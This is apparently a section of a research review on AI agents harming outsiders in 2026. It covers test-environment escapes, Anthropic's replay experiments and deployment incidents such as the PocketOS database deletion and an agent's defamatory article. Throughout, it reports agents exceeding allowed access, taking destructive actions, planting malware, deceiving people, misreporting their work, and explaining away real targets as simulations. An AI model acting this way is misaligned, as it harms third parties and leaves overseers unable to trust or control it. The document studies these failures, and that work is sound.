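The single catch is much weaker evidence about how well the defences work. It would be only about twice as likely if people caught 99% of malicious changes like this one as if they caught 50%, so it shouldn't make anyone much more confident that the rate is the higher one. Five independent catches in a row would be about 30 times as likely at the higher rate. AISI reported several failed attempts, but they were mostly parts of one campaign against the same few people, so they aren't independent trials.

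A near miss also can't show how much damage success would have done, because that depends on who would have run the code and what their computers could reach. Järviniemi and colleagues mention that the maintainer's software had only a few downloads per release, so an accepted change would probably have compromised the developer and a handful of users. That would be a moderate incident at most, unless one of them held credentials for something larger.

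The same trick in a popular code library could have done far more harm, but it would probably have been less likely to work, because more people usually check changes to such libraries.

AISI asks for caution because it observed a small number of events under unusual conditions and has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is a good reason not to apply its results to ordinary customers' agents. The results still matter, because testers deliberately run powerful models without filters, and Demir had no part in the test.

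### The Meta and Google intrusions

Meta's case became public on 5 August, the day after AISI's. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 was taking a hacking test run by Irregular, the firm that had built the exercises in Anthropic's four cases. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, said on NPR that the model was told to hack something and hacked a real company instead of the test targets.

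A Meta spokesperson told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently" given the model internet access, and that the model then "exploited a security vulnerability" in another company (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" fault as in Anthropic's cases and involved no sophisticated hacking, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

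Meta did not name the company, and Huo called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". The early reports do not cover what the model accessed, how long it stayed or how anyone found out. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. In a letter dated 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that misconfigurations were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and called for federal rules on containing models during tests and disclosing what goes wrong.

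Google's case happened earlier but took longer to become public. In May, Irregular ran a capture-the-flag exercise with Gemini models. A faulty set-up gave the models access to the open internet, where they broke into three companies' servers. The Wall Street Journal reported this in September and Google confirmed the details, according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

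*Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* (Menon, 2026) reports that the models got in by guessing passwords and using leaked logins. These methods were as basic as the ones in Anthropic's cases.

Kerns reports that Gemini retrieved no information from the three companies. If that is correct, these were the least harmful of the successful break-ins. But first accounts of these cases can be too favourable, as Anthropic's July report on Opus 4.7 was.

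In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the case quiet for months. About four months passed between the test and the news, but it's less clear how long Google had known. Irregular told OpenAI of a similar case on 29 July and has also reported related incidents involving other labs. If Google heard at about the same time, it kept quiet for nearly two months rather than four. Because the accounts don't name the victims, readers also can't check how soon the three companies learned of the intrusions.

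OpenAI's case with Irregular resembles Opus 4.7's mistake. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real website and operated it with credentials it had found. Irregular has found no impact beyond the site's own data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named the business its model hit, so both models may have hit the same one.

Irregular's tests therefore exposed outsiders to models from four developers. The cases share a tester and, at least for Anthropic and Meta, the same fault, so they aren't independent evidence of how often test environments fail. They do suggest that attacking whatever looks like a target isn't specific to the way Anthropic trains Claude. The strength of that evidence depends on how many agents had an open connection but kept to their proper targets, and the companies' brief statements don't give that number.

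Outsiders may also remain exposed. Irregular accepted in a post-mortem that it had unintentionally given models internet access, but said that fully testing their hacking abilities requires it, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. AISI has decided that testers should have to justify an open connection each time, and that monitoring should be able to block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

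### What decided how bad it became

An agent could harm outsiders only if its test set-up gave it internet access, but that access didn't determine how much harm followed. AISI's agents had internet access in all 122 runs, and AISI found nothing out of scope in 112 of them.

In the UK case, the agent kept trying after its malware had been exposed, and only other people's caution kept it from succeeding. In the Google case, the victims' defences failed, and the damage seems to have stayed small because the agents took nothing. For Meta, the public evidence shows only that the victim's defences failed at the point of entry.

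| Case | What seems to have decided the outcome | Level |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The defences: Demir, the maintainer and the traffic alert | Near miss, with minor harm in people's time |
| Meta | Unclear after the model got in | Moderate, provisionally |
| Google | The agents, which reportedly took no information | Moderate for each company, at the low end |

The harm was minor on the scale used here, even though most of it fell on people who weren't paid for their time. Demir and the maintainer spent time fending off an attacker, and GitHub's staff had to help remove what the agents left behind. AISI says it has found no real-world harm, which is fair if harm means stolen data or broken systems.

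The Meta and Google grades are based only on the intrusions, which are assumed to have ended within days. No public account of either case describes harm at the serious level.

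## Experiments on when agents act against outsiders

Each incident of 2026 happened once, so the records can't show what would have made the agent behave differently. Mythos 5 might have left PyPI alone if there had been clearer signs that the internet was real, and Opus 4.7 might not have targeted a business because of its name if the prompt had listed the permitted targets. Researchers can test these guesses by replaying the runs with something changed, or by giving agents new tasks that include an obstacle.

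### Replaying a run from the middle

An agent's next action depends on the text it is given, which contains the task and a record of what has happened so far, and on some randomness. In resampling, researchers save that text, cut it off before any action they choose, and give it back to the same model, which is then in the same position as before. They can replay it fifty times and count how often the model attacks, then change one piece of evidence in the record and replay it another fifty times to see whether the count changes.

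If an agent keeps no memory between runs, researchers can repeat the same scenario many times, then change one detail and measure how much that detail affects the agent's behaviour.

The effect of an edit is

effect = P(attack | edited record) − P(attack | original record)

Each probability is an estimate from n replays, with a 95% margin of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A rate of 50% from 20 replays therefore has a margin of about 22 percentage points either way.

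Anthropic resampled three of its four incidents, all but the early Opus 4.6 incident. It doesn't give the number of replays for most of these tests, though the number can sometimes be estimated from the percentages. A language model judged what the agent did in each replay, and in longer replays a Claude model also simulated the responses from websites and other systems.

The rates depend heavily on how each experiment is designed. Two of the experiments restart Mythos 5 at the same moment, just before it committed to uploading the malicious package. In one, it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, and in the other it went ahead in about 77%. The experiments covered different numbers of turns and counted different things, so neither figure is the true rate. Anthropic puts more trust in comparisons between an edited record and the original, because the same judge scores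 both with the same strictness.

A replay also starts from the agent's own earlier actions, which may include hours of misbehaviour. Resampling can therefore show what would have stopped an agent at a given point, but not how often agents reach that point.

### How much proof Mythos 5 needed

Anthropic edited the record at the moment of commitment to make the systems around the agent look more real, for example by adding security certificate details. After the edits, the model wrote in 88% of replays that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the exercise about as often as before. In one replay, it wrote that it might be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

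The researchers then added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With this line added, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

Mythos 5 mostly backed off once the record left no doubt that a target was real, so it wasn't indifferent to attacking real systems, but it was willing to risk harming strangers. When researchers paused one replay and asked for the probability that the target was real, the model answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. With a 5% chance of harming strangers, it should have checked the target before continuing instead of revising its estimate. Across the cases where the model admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when challenged,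 and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

The model's answers are weaker evidence than its actions, because they varied with how and when researchers asked. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the exchange as private, and in 13% otherwise. Shortly after the agent committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers accepted that its actions might affect real systems. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published the package, by which time it had done a great deal of work but little about the internet had changed.

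### Permission, and how long a reminder lasts

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real business, so more evidence of that made no difference, but evidence about permission did. The researchers restarted the run from around the point of the attack under four conditions.

| What the record contained | Only read pages or user data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system | Any contact with the business |
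|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| Added proof that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| Added notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| Added note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are all consistent with 48 replays per condition. If that is the right number, the 2.1% was a single replay, and the drop from 69% to 23% is far too large to be chance.

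The model raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of the replays Anthropic checked for this. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none.

A written limit therefore helps, but its effect can fade. The researchers inserted a message into Mythos 5's record telling it to touch only the systems named in its task, and varied how many turns passed before the next harmful step. When the message was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% with one turn in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. Without the message it never stopped. The figures are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 replays per condition, so the differences between 55%, 45% and 40% may be noise, though the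 fall from 90% to 40% probably isn't.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. The pattern may also help explain why the agent in the UK case targeted a stranger's project even though its prompt listed the permitted networks. An agent may take hundreds of actions between reading a rule at the top of its prompt and needing to apply it.

### The model that usually kept going

The research model backed off within ten actions 5.5% of the time. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 further actions. If the decision depended on something that stayed the same throughout, it might have carried on for as long as it was running. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

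When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the model never backed off. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model always stopped when this opening said the situation was real, and always continued when it said the internet was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate of stopping to 14%, which suggests that tampering with a model's reasoning can have some effect regardless of the wording.

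Researchers asked the model 300 times whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no 225 times, but continued with the task in 210 of those cases, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or after narrowing its plan.

Anthropic also replayed the old records to newer models to see what they would do next. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of Mythos 5's record, but proceeded in nearly every replay of the research model's. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in roughly 75% to 85% of replays of each of the three records. Opus 5's results varied so much between records that a single number for how reckless a model is can be badly misleading.

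### Rebuilding the exercise from scratch

To measure how often agents act harmfully when they start from the beginning, Anthropic simulated the incidents. An AI auditor played the people and systems that the agent interacted with. In the main scenario, the agent attempted a capture-the-flag exercise that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. A run counted as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

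Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports a sample of 150 runs, which probably means 150 per model, since 50 runs per model couldn't produce 31% or 33%. If so, the margins of error are about 6 to 8 points. Chance is then very unlikely to explain the gap between Mythos 5 and its successors, but it could easily explain the 2-point gap between those two.

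A separate scenario gave the models ordinary software, data engineering and system maintenance tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of the test environment, and measured how often they tried to cross it.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the environment during ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
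| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worse than all its other released models in every replication, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 scores higher for attempts to leave its environment. The two columns are only loosely related. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its environment during ordinary work, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Opus 4.7, whose real attack caused the largest documented loss of data among the Claude cases, has one of the lower scores in the hacking column.

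The researchers also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with weaknesses that were easy to exploit, to test the models' willingness to attack rather than their skill. None of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in conditions that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating in training can make it more willing to attack outsiders, though a single specially trained model can't show how much this contributed to OpenAI's case.

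### Why a simulation can mislead

These rates may be too high, partly because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and so pushed harder than a fixed exercise would. Anthropic also doesn't know how often ordinary use combines an impossible task with unclear permission.

A deeper problem is that agents were right when they called the situation fake. In every severely harmful run, the model seemed to regard the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that whoever it was dealing with was a bot or an actor. A language model had written the messages from the "people", which may have revealed that they were not real.

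An agent that acts against outsiders only when it believes it is in a simulation isn't dangerous, unless it is bad at telling simulations from reality. The July incidents show that Mythos 5 was bad at this. So an agent that correctly guesses it is in a simulation is only partly excused, because the same behaviour could do harm if it guessed wrong on the real internet. The simulation can't measure how often the newer models would make that mistake, which is what an outsider would want to know.

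These experiments can also underestimate harmful behaviour. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, and a short test can miss behaviour that appears only after a thousand actions.

The tests that developers report in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, can miss a lot. In its card for Mythos 5, written before the incidents came to light, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", though it warned that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" for a user's goals and that the model's internal activity suggested it was aware of crossing a line. In the later hacking replication, Mythos 5 was severely harmful about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic has explained that before the incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within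 its limits.

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's card, reports that Mythos Preview failed a test of destructive actions 0.8% of the time, against 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. More capable models can therefore be less destructive on a given test. The test is useful for comparing models in the situations it covers, but a later model, Mythos 5, still uploaded malware to PyPI.

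### Ordinary tasks with an obstacle in the way

All the replayed incidents began with an instruction to hack something. If agents harmed outsiders only when given such instructions, most organisations would have little to fear from other people's AI office assistants.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent experiment on this question. The researchers gave agents built on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic tasks such as fetching a file or summarising a document, and introduced everyday errors such as a missing file, a web page that didn't exist or a site that refused further requests. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (about 65%), the agent did at least one thing the researchers rated as a medium or high risk to security, privacy or safety.

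That figure isn't a rate of harm to outsiders. It includes agents that gave themselves extra powers on the user's own machine or made false claims in their reports. The category closest to the present question is unauthorised contact with third parties. When a file was missing from a researcher's web page, the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 depended on the software that ran it:

| Software running GPT-5 | Runs with third-party outreach, out of 120 |
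|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | 65 |
| OpenAI Codex | 40 |
| Magentic-One | 8 |
| Claw Code | 0 |

Every row used the same model, so the software around it can make a large difference. The counts include contact that an agent planned or attempted, and the email tool only simulated sending. In one run, a website kept refusing an agent's requests for a dataset. The agent found the site owner's résumé online, took an email address from it, wrote to the owner asking for the data, and then searched the owner's public code for the file. This would have been a nuisance to the owner, which ranks as minor on the scale from minor to catastrophic.

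The experiment had one real consequence. In a trial run, Jha and colleagues asked an agent for a text file that didn't exist on a researcher's website. The agent then read every text file in that person's public code repositories. One file held a well-known set of safety test questions, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

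Agents left 41% of the risky acts they completed out of their final reports, so users often couldn't have known what had happened. More reasoning effort didn't make risky acts rarer, and five of the 13 types of risky behaviour became more common as OpenAI's models became more capable.

Jha and colleagues call their findings a lower bound, which is fair in the sense that agents can misbehave in ways that the seven kinds of error didn't bring out. But the 65% figure is not a lower bound for ordinary runs, most of which don't hit an error of this kind. The researchers also relied on a language model to label the runs. In one check, 96.5% of its behaviour labels matched those of human experts. A second model gave the same answer about whether a run contained risky behaviour 82% of the time.

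Irregular, the testing company behind the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, had also studied agents doing routine work. *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes its agents doing research, looking after backups and drafting social media posts in a simulated company. Some of them broke into the company's internal wiki, switched off its antivirus software or got a password past its filters. The prompts never mentioned hacking, but they included the kind of encouragement many companies use, such as telling the agent to find a way to proceed after an error. In the wiki case, one agent reported that it lacked access, but another refused to accept this and kept demanding results.

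Irregular says only that this happened in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which is too vague to show how often. The summary also describes the behaviour as arising without adversarial prompting, yet a malicious user had asked for the post containing the password, and the file that the antivirus software blocked was malware. In every case, the victim was the company that ran the agents. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can start hacking during routine work than that their hacking reaches outsiders.

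Truffle Security's *LLM Safety Tests* is a cleaner version of the test, using 30 imitation websites of outside companies. Each site had an article that an agent could reach only by exploiting a flaw, and Truffle told the agent only to find the article. It ran each of two Claude models 30 times on each site, for 1,800 runs in total, and titled its account "Claude Tried to Hack 30 Companies. Nobody Asked It To." The title refers to attempts and doesn't give a rate, and no real company was at risk.

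*Agents of Chaos* used live accounts instead. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands. One agent gave a person with no authority over it a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine of them. Another refused to give out a social security number (an invented one) but forwarded the whole email that contained it. An agent that had spent its first week emailing members of the lab described this in a public post that named six of them without their consent.

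The last of these cases best matches a bounded task that affects other people, because nobody had tricked the agent into naming anyone. In most of the other cases, researchers were trying to make the agents fail and didn't aim to estimate how often they fail. The agents also showed less initiative than those in the hacking exercises. They usually asked their owners for instructions, even when told to act alone, and refused some attempts to manipulate them.

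Agents can also treat one another as obstacles. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic told three groups of Claude agents working on one machine to convert the same kind of software into different programming languages. The groups attacked one another over the workspace. Their assignments did not call for attacks, but each group's work interfered with the others'.

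### Impossible tasks, unstated limits and false beliefs

The best evidence that blocked tasks cause risky acts comes from runs in which nothing blocked the task. Jha and colleagues applied their labels to 406 successful, error-free runs of the same errands and found one medium-risk act and no high-risk ones. Excluding any error-free runs that failed makes this group look slightly safer, but that can't explain most of such a large gap.

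Giving an agent permission to stop helps. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns in every replay. When it got the same offer later, after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission to stop seems to work best before the agent has started looking for another way to proceed.

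Training can have a similar effect. Anthropic trained a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 further on a wider set of the kind of exercises that the released version had missed. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

Neither Opus 4.7 nor the early Opus 4.6 described the outsiders it attacked as simulated, so an agent can do harm without falsely believing that its target is simulated. Clear limits made the most difference for Opus 4.7. For Mythos 5 and the research model, certainty that the target was real made more difference than hints that it was.

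Nobody has yet varied all three conditions separately. That would take eight versions of one exercise, with the task possible or impossible, the limits stated or unstated, and the target plainly real or ambiguous. The hacking replication combined an impossible task with doubts about what was real, so how much each contributed to its 82% is unknown. When researchers gave the research model unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, which ruled out one target but left the task impossible, it attacked nobody. In every replay, though, it looked for another target that might be simulated.

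## Harm to outsiders from agents in ordinary use

People also use AI agents for everyday jobs such as fixing code, sending emails and shopping. Some of these agents have harmed outsiders without being told to attack anything. In the worst well-documented case, a coding agent did the damage with one command in nine seconds.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a coding tool. It came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway and used for its live database.

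According to PocketOS founder Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The agent went looking for an access token and found one that Crane had stored in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed its holder to delete live data.

The agent then sent one command to Railway's API, which lets programs give the service instructions. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately, without asking for confirmation. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API treated the command like any other with a valid credential.

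PocketOS had backups, but they were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The deletion had taken about nine seconds, but more than 30 hours later the companies were still without their recent records, and Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

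Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the company got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, regardless of what its customers set up, but these did not help people at rental counters on Saturday morning. The API now waits 48 hours before permanently deleting anything.

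The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Either way, PocketOS could have kept a backup somewhere else, and Railway could have given the API the same delay as the website. Any one of these precautions would have prevented most of the harm, even if the agent had behaved the same way.

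The agent could also have asked first. When Crane demanded an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. This explanation fits the facts but is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule as written didn't cover the deletion.

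The third parties were the rental companies, which had agreed to use PocketOS's software but not to give an AI agent access to their bookings. Their losses depended on what the token controlled.

### An article about a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make the library slightly faster. According to Willison's 2026 post on the case, the proposal answered a request labelled "Good first issue", which software projects use to mark jobs suited to newcomers. Matplotlib requires that a human who understands the code vouch for each contribution. MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, so Shambaugh closed the proposal.

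The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published an article of about 1,100 words. It accused him of prejudice and insecurity and of protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the article also presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but left the article online.

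Its operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator claims to have sent it little more than replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and says they didn't order the article or read it before it was published. A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down and not to leak private information. Nothing in the file mentioned attacking people. The agent could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the lines appeared.

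In a later post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the article, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Part of his evidence is the account's activity record, which shows that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. This makes a human author unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the operator prompted the article with one angry message, and nobody can check the operator's story.

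According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This precaution protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about. The operator also left the agent running for six days after its article appeared.

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply, and he described the attack on his reputation as ineffectual. He was unusually well prepared, because he knew straight away that the author was an AI and had already had his personal information removed from data brokers. Someone else might have been frightened, or might have accepted the code to end the argument. Accepting it would probably have done little damage here, since it was only a small speed-up, but the same pressure could help get harmful code into a library that millions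 of people use.

In its coverage of the story, the news site Ars Technica then attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later retracted the article. A journalist, not the agent, was responsible for that, but it wouldn't have happened if the agent hadn't made Shambaugh newsworthy.

### Emails that nobody asked for

AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. One goal in 2025 was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". The agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and emailed charities to promote it. For another goal, they made a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists.

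Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the project's four Claude agents tried to send about 300 of these emails in two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

Most of the emails contained false statements. The charity Heifer International had turned down the benefits tool twice. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and the claim grew as they passed it on. They eventually told other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they had decided to lie. One of them had both the refusal and the supposed validation in its notes and didn't seem to notice the conflict.

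A false endorsement is worse than ordinary spam because another charity might rely on it and because Heifer had not agreed to the use of its name. But no charity is known to have acted on one of these emails.

On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in AI Village had the goal "Do random acts of kindness". One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, found an email address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and within about six minutes had sent him a long message of thanks. Pike replied in public that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs and found that the agent had also thanked two other well-known programmers that morning. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*,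 the agents had taken the goal to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers".

People at AI Village chose the goals but didn't approve individual emails. After Pike's complaint, they told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, said they probably should have done so when the agents began writing to charities, but he thought the emails had wasted very little time. That is surely right for any one recipient, but if 300 people each lost five minutes, the total would be 25 hours, and nobody had asked them whether the experiment was worth it.

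Willison objected less to the mistakes in the emails than to the lack of human review before they went out. He also noted that an instruction is a weak safeguard, because an agent with a web browser can sign up for another email account, as Mythos 5 did before publishing its malicious package.

In May 2026 Willison made the same complaint about a different experiment. An agent ordering from real suppliers often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its orders after making a mistake. It also gave the police a diagram that they had to send back for revision. The suppliers and the police had to spend working time on its errors, a greater burden than reading an unwanted thank-you note.

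### Amazon's lawsuit over a shopping agent

Those outsiders were never asked for consent, but Amazon had refused it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity then declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

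Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon alleged that Comet broke the site's terms of service, made shopping there worse and put customers' privacy at risk. None of these alleged harms involves lost data or an outage.

Perplexity argued that its users had authorised the Assistant to act for them in their own accounts. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant off the site while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the Assistant needed Amazon's permission, regardless of what the account holders had allowed.

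The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed and threw out the injunction on 4 August. It concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with help from the Assistant. The court relied on how the software works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The court wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

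The judges also thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The lawyer McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had earlier called the district court's decision "shockingly poor".

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

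The ruling may not protect the operators of agents that go beyond what their users asked. A shopper who asks the Assistant to buy batteries on Amazon is naturally described as using Amazon, but if someone asks an agent to fix a staging environment and it deletes a live database, it is much harder to say that the person deleted it. Courts could treat the second case differently because, according to Retail Insight Network, the court limited its decision to the facts in front of it and set no general rule about AI agents.

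The case also shows that lack of consent and damage are separate issues. Amazon explicitly objected in advance but has so far shown little harm, while the car rental companies had no chance to object and had a weekend of business disrupted.

### How serious the harm was

| Case | How far a person steered the agent | Level of harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A person set the task but nobody asked for a deletion | Moderate for the rental companies, near the top of the level |
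| Matplotlib | The operator set a broad job and, by their own account, gave almost no guidance | Minor |
| AI Village | People set the goals and approved no emails | Minor |
| The agent that ordered supplies | No person checked its messages | Minor |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Users told the agent what to buy | Nothing proven, and minor at most on what Amazon alleges |

The moderate grade for PocketOS depends on Railway having recovered the data. Otherwise, the rental companies would have permanently lost three months of bookings, and some would have been seriously harmed. They kept operating on the Saturday with the help of manual work, so their business didn't halt. The evidence for their losses comes mainly from Crane, who was angry with Railway and had already contacted lawyers.

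The scale fits the matplotlib case poorly because it measures staff time, data and money but not reputation. Shambaugh's lost hours are minor. A false article that led to someone losing their job would be worse, even if no organisation lost money.

PocketOS is also the only one of the harmful cases that clearly involves a short horizon and a narrow scope. The agent had one bounded task and made the deletion while trying to finish it. MJ Rathbun had a standing job and files that preserved its memory between sessions, and reducing global poverty is a very broad goal. Those two cases are still relevant because neither the article nor the emails needed a long-term plan. Someone could fairly argue that a tighter task would have prevented both, but it would not have helped the rental companies in the PocketOS case, where the task was already narrow.

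### Harms that nobody reports

The public knows about these cases largely because of who was involved. Crane and Shambaugh wrote about what had happened to them, Pike is famous, and Amazon can afford to sue. A small charity that wastes an hour on an agent's false claims will probably delete the email without publicising the incident.

In *Poll*, the programmer Sutter says companies in many industries regularly tell him about agents that deleted live data, caused outages or acted after being told not to. He names none of the companies, and the reports don't show whether outsiders were harmed. But many businesses hold other people's records, as PocketOS did, so some of these failures have probably affected customers.

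Those customers might not know that an AI agent was involved. A company that loses data can apologise for an outage and has little reason to volunteer that an agent was to blame. Outsiders can also find it hard to recognise an agent, especially one that looks like an ordinary browser. Other agents have been easier to identify: AI Village's emails carried a notice that an AI had written them, and MJ Rathbun's profile made it fairly obvious that it was an AI.

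A count of recorded incidents can leave out most of the victims. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as one incident, although it disrupted many rental companies.

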